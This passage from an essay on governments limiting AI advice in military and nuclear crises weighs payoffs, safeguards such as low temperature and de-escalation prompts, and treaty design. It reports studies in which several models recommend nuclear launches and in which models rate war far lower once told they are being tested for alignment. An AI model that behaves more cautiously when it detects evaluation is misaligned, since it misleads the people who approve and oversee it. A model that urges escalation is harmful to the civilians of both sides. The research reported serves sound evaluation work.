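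The language of a request can also change a model's advice. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed country facing an opponent that could not strike back. When the country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40 per cent of English runs and in none of the Japanese ones. Five of the models recommended launching in most runs whatever the language. The prompt described an academic game in which a launch guaranteed victory, and it did not mention civilians, so these rates are a poor guide to advice in a real crisis. Touchent also did not test Chinese. If Washington and Beijing agreed on a safety test for models, they would have to run it in both English and Chinese.

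Another weakness of tests is that a model may answer differently when it is told that it is being tested. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, how willing they would be, as a country's leader, to start a war. The average was 20.7 on a scale from 0 to 100. It fell to 7.3 when Chupilkin added one sentence saying that this was a test of alignment with human values, and every model's average fell. Without that sentence, the chance of success influenced the ratings most for 17 of the 20 models, but with it, civilian casualties had the most influence for 12.

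The sentence was unusually blunt, and a subtler sign of a test might have less effect. But two governments could approve a model because it was cautious in a formal test and then get more aggressive advice from it during a real crisis.

These experiments give good reason to expect unreliable advice, but none of them measures *h* or *s*. Choosing a nuclear threat from a list is different from going to war, and in the reef case several people handled the model's advice before any ship moved. The false report about the Chinese ship's cargo illustrates shared risk more directly because, if CNN's sources are right, one American analyst's use of a chatbot put both countries in danger.

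### Does the advice improve decisions?

There is little public evidence for the objection's assumption that advisers lead to better decisions. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a research review, found no paper that tested whether decisions made with AI-assisted intelligence were faster, more accurate or better calibrated. The reviewed studies did show that models can draft organised reports, and one system's citations were 96 per cent accurate. At that rate, a report with 25 citations would contain one bad citation on average. Checking citations would also not reveal the error in the reef memo, because a summary can cite every source correctly and still leave out the garbled radio call.

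Armed forces may have better evidence that they keep secret. The time saved is also valuable in itself, since the model summarised in minutes what would have taken one officer eight hours to read. Whether it improves the decision depends on what the staff do with the extra time, such as checking the original reports or just sending the page up sooner.

These experiments also do not measure *r*, the advantage over a rival that abstains. *r* is probably large when the first side to act wins, as in a race to find and destroy missiles. In the reef case, both governments would have gained from learning about the steering failure, and neither needed to learn about it before the other.

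Leaders may still act as if the edge were large. Erskine and Miller describe a widespread belief in a global AI race, which gives states a reason to adopt these systems quickly. A leader who believes in the race and is too impressed by a model's fluent answers will overestimate *a* and *r*, and may refuse or break a limit that would have benefited the country.

### Rules that a state would keep anyway

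A government can avoid much of the problem by adopting safeguards that help it even if its rival does nothing. Elbaum and Panter tested two simple ones in a version of Rivera's war game, using a small model, Mistral-7B. Lowering the model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are, from 1 to 0.01 cut the average escalation score by 48 per cent. In a separate test, telling the model to write about ways to de-escalate before choosing an action cut the score by 57 per cent and eliminated nuclear actions.

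Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their experiment does not establish that, because it used one small model and did not measure whether the simulated countries achieved anything besides less escalation. A model that always recommended doing nothing would have scored very well. But the experiment suggests that some safeguards take almost no effort to add, since the instructions it tested were under 50 words.

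Suppose that both governments in the payoff model use advisers, and that safeguards reduce *h* from 2 to 1 and *s* from 3 to 1. A government that adopts the safeguards alone improves its result from −4 to −1. Its rival's result also improves, from −4 to −2, because the shared risk has fallen. If both adopt them, each gets 1, which is better than if neither used advisers. Good safeguards could therefore remove the need for a limit on use.

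Lin considers AI less risky to use when mistakes have small consequences, companies already use something similar, and people have time to check the output against a clear correct answer. It also helps if the rest of the system can work without the AI and staff can limit the damage when it fails. By these standards, Lin considers judging an adversary's intentions and recommending courses of action poor uses. The staff in the reef case asked the model to do both within three hours. Translating the intercepted radio calls would have been a better use, because a linguist could check the translation.

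A ministry could follow these criteria by using models to translate and search but not to judge intent. If it did ask a model for options, it could ask five times and show the leader how much the answers differed. Because of Chupilkin's findings, it should also test models with requests that don't look like tests.

The best argument against relying on safeguards is that governments may drop them under pressure. Checking the original reports takes officers and time, and a ministry that fears its rival is moving faster may skip it. If safeguards reduced the advantage from AI advice more than they reduced errors, a government would be as tempted to drop them as to break a limit. A government could make its safeguards harder to drop by building them into the software and practising them in exercises. It would get most of the benefit even though its rival could not be sure that it followed them.

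### A limit on nuclear advice only

Two governments could also limit AI only where its errors would be most dangerous. For example, they could ban model-written advice about using nuclear weapons and still let ministries use models for other work. A ministry would lose little under this ban, since few officials advise on nuclear use and they can prepare options in peacetime, but a wrong recommendation could be catastrophic for both sides. For such advice, *h* + *s* is probably greater than *a* + *r*, so each government should want to abstain whatever the other does.

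Lin's discussion of the 1979 false alarm supports this view. He argues that an AI system that combined all the data from warning sensors would almost certainly have mistaken the training tape for a real attack, because the tape supplied the data that such an attack would produce. A language model summarising the same warnings would have had the same problem.

The strongest counterargument is that speed may matter most in nuclear decisions. A leader with ten minutes to respond to a warning has no time for careful human review and might find a quick AI summary very useful. But the advice may also be worst under that pressure, as the effect of deadlines on GPT-5.2 in Payne's games suggests. A government could reduce the need for speed by keeping forces that can survive a first strike, so that its leader could wait for better information.

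Critics could also ask why governments should sign a limit that they would keep anyway. One reason is that staff do not always do what is best for their government, and a signed promise gives ministers a reason to issue clear orders. Negotiations might also change the mind of a rival that had overestimated the value of AI advice. Fujimoto and Benz write that arms control is based on recognizing that even adversaries can both benefit from an agreement. But leaders would have to avoid overselling the promise the way Clinton oversold the detargeting pledges.

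If a government worries that AI summaries from conventional staff work will reach nuclear briefings, it could require its nuclear planners to work from original reports whenever a crisis became serious. That would protect its leader from bad summaries whether or not the rival did the same.

### Leaving a limit, letting it expire or refusing it

A withdrawal clause lets a government leave if it believes its rival is cheating or if circumstances change. The INF Treaty required six months' notice. The United States publicly accused Russia of a violation in 2014, gave notice in February 2019 and left that August. Six months would be too long for a limit on AI advice, because a crisis would be over by then. Negotiators could instead allow either side to suspend the limit immediately and explain afterward.

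A right to suspend the limit at once protects a government only against cheating that it discovers, so it is less useful to the side with the more secretive rival. It could also make a crisis worse, because the rival might take the announcement of a suspension as a sign that an attack was coming.

An expiry date ends a limit even if neither side has discovered a breach. The two sides could agree to limit nuclear advice for two years and renew the limit only if both still wanted it. During those years, each could run exercises with and without models to better estimate *a* and *h* for its own staff. But a useful limit may lapse because relations are bad, which is when the two sides need it most. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026.

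Some governments may refuse any limit, which would be reasonable if AI advice turned out to be very valuable, or if it gave such an edge that a rival would almost certainly cheat. Both conditions could easily hold for a ban covering a whole defence ministry, because it would stop thousands of harmless tasks and greatly reward a secret violation. The case for refusing a limit on nuclear advice is much weaker, because a government that gave up such advice while its rival kept using it would probably lose little.

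A state that refuses also loses any chance that an agreement would make the rival more careful. The rival's staff would remain free to act on a false summary, and a war that began that way would harm both countries. A government that refuses because it fears being cheated still has good reason to tell its own leader which pages a model helped to write.
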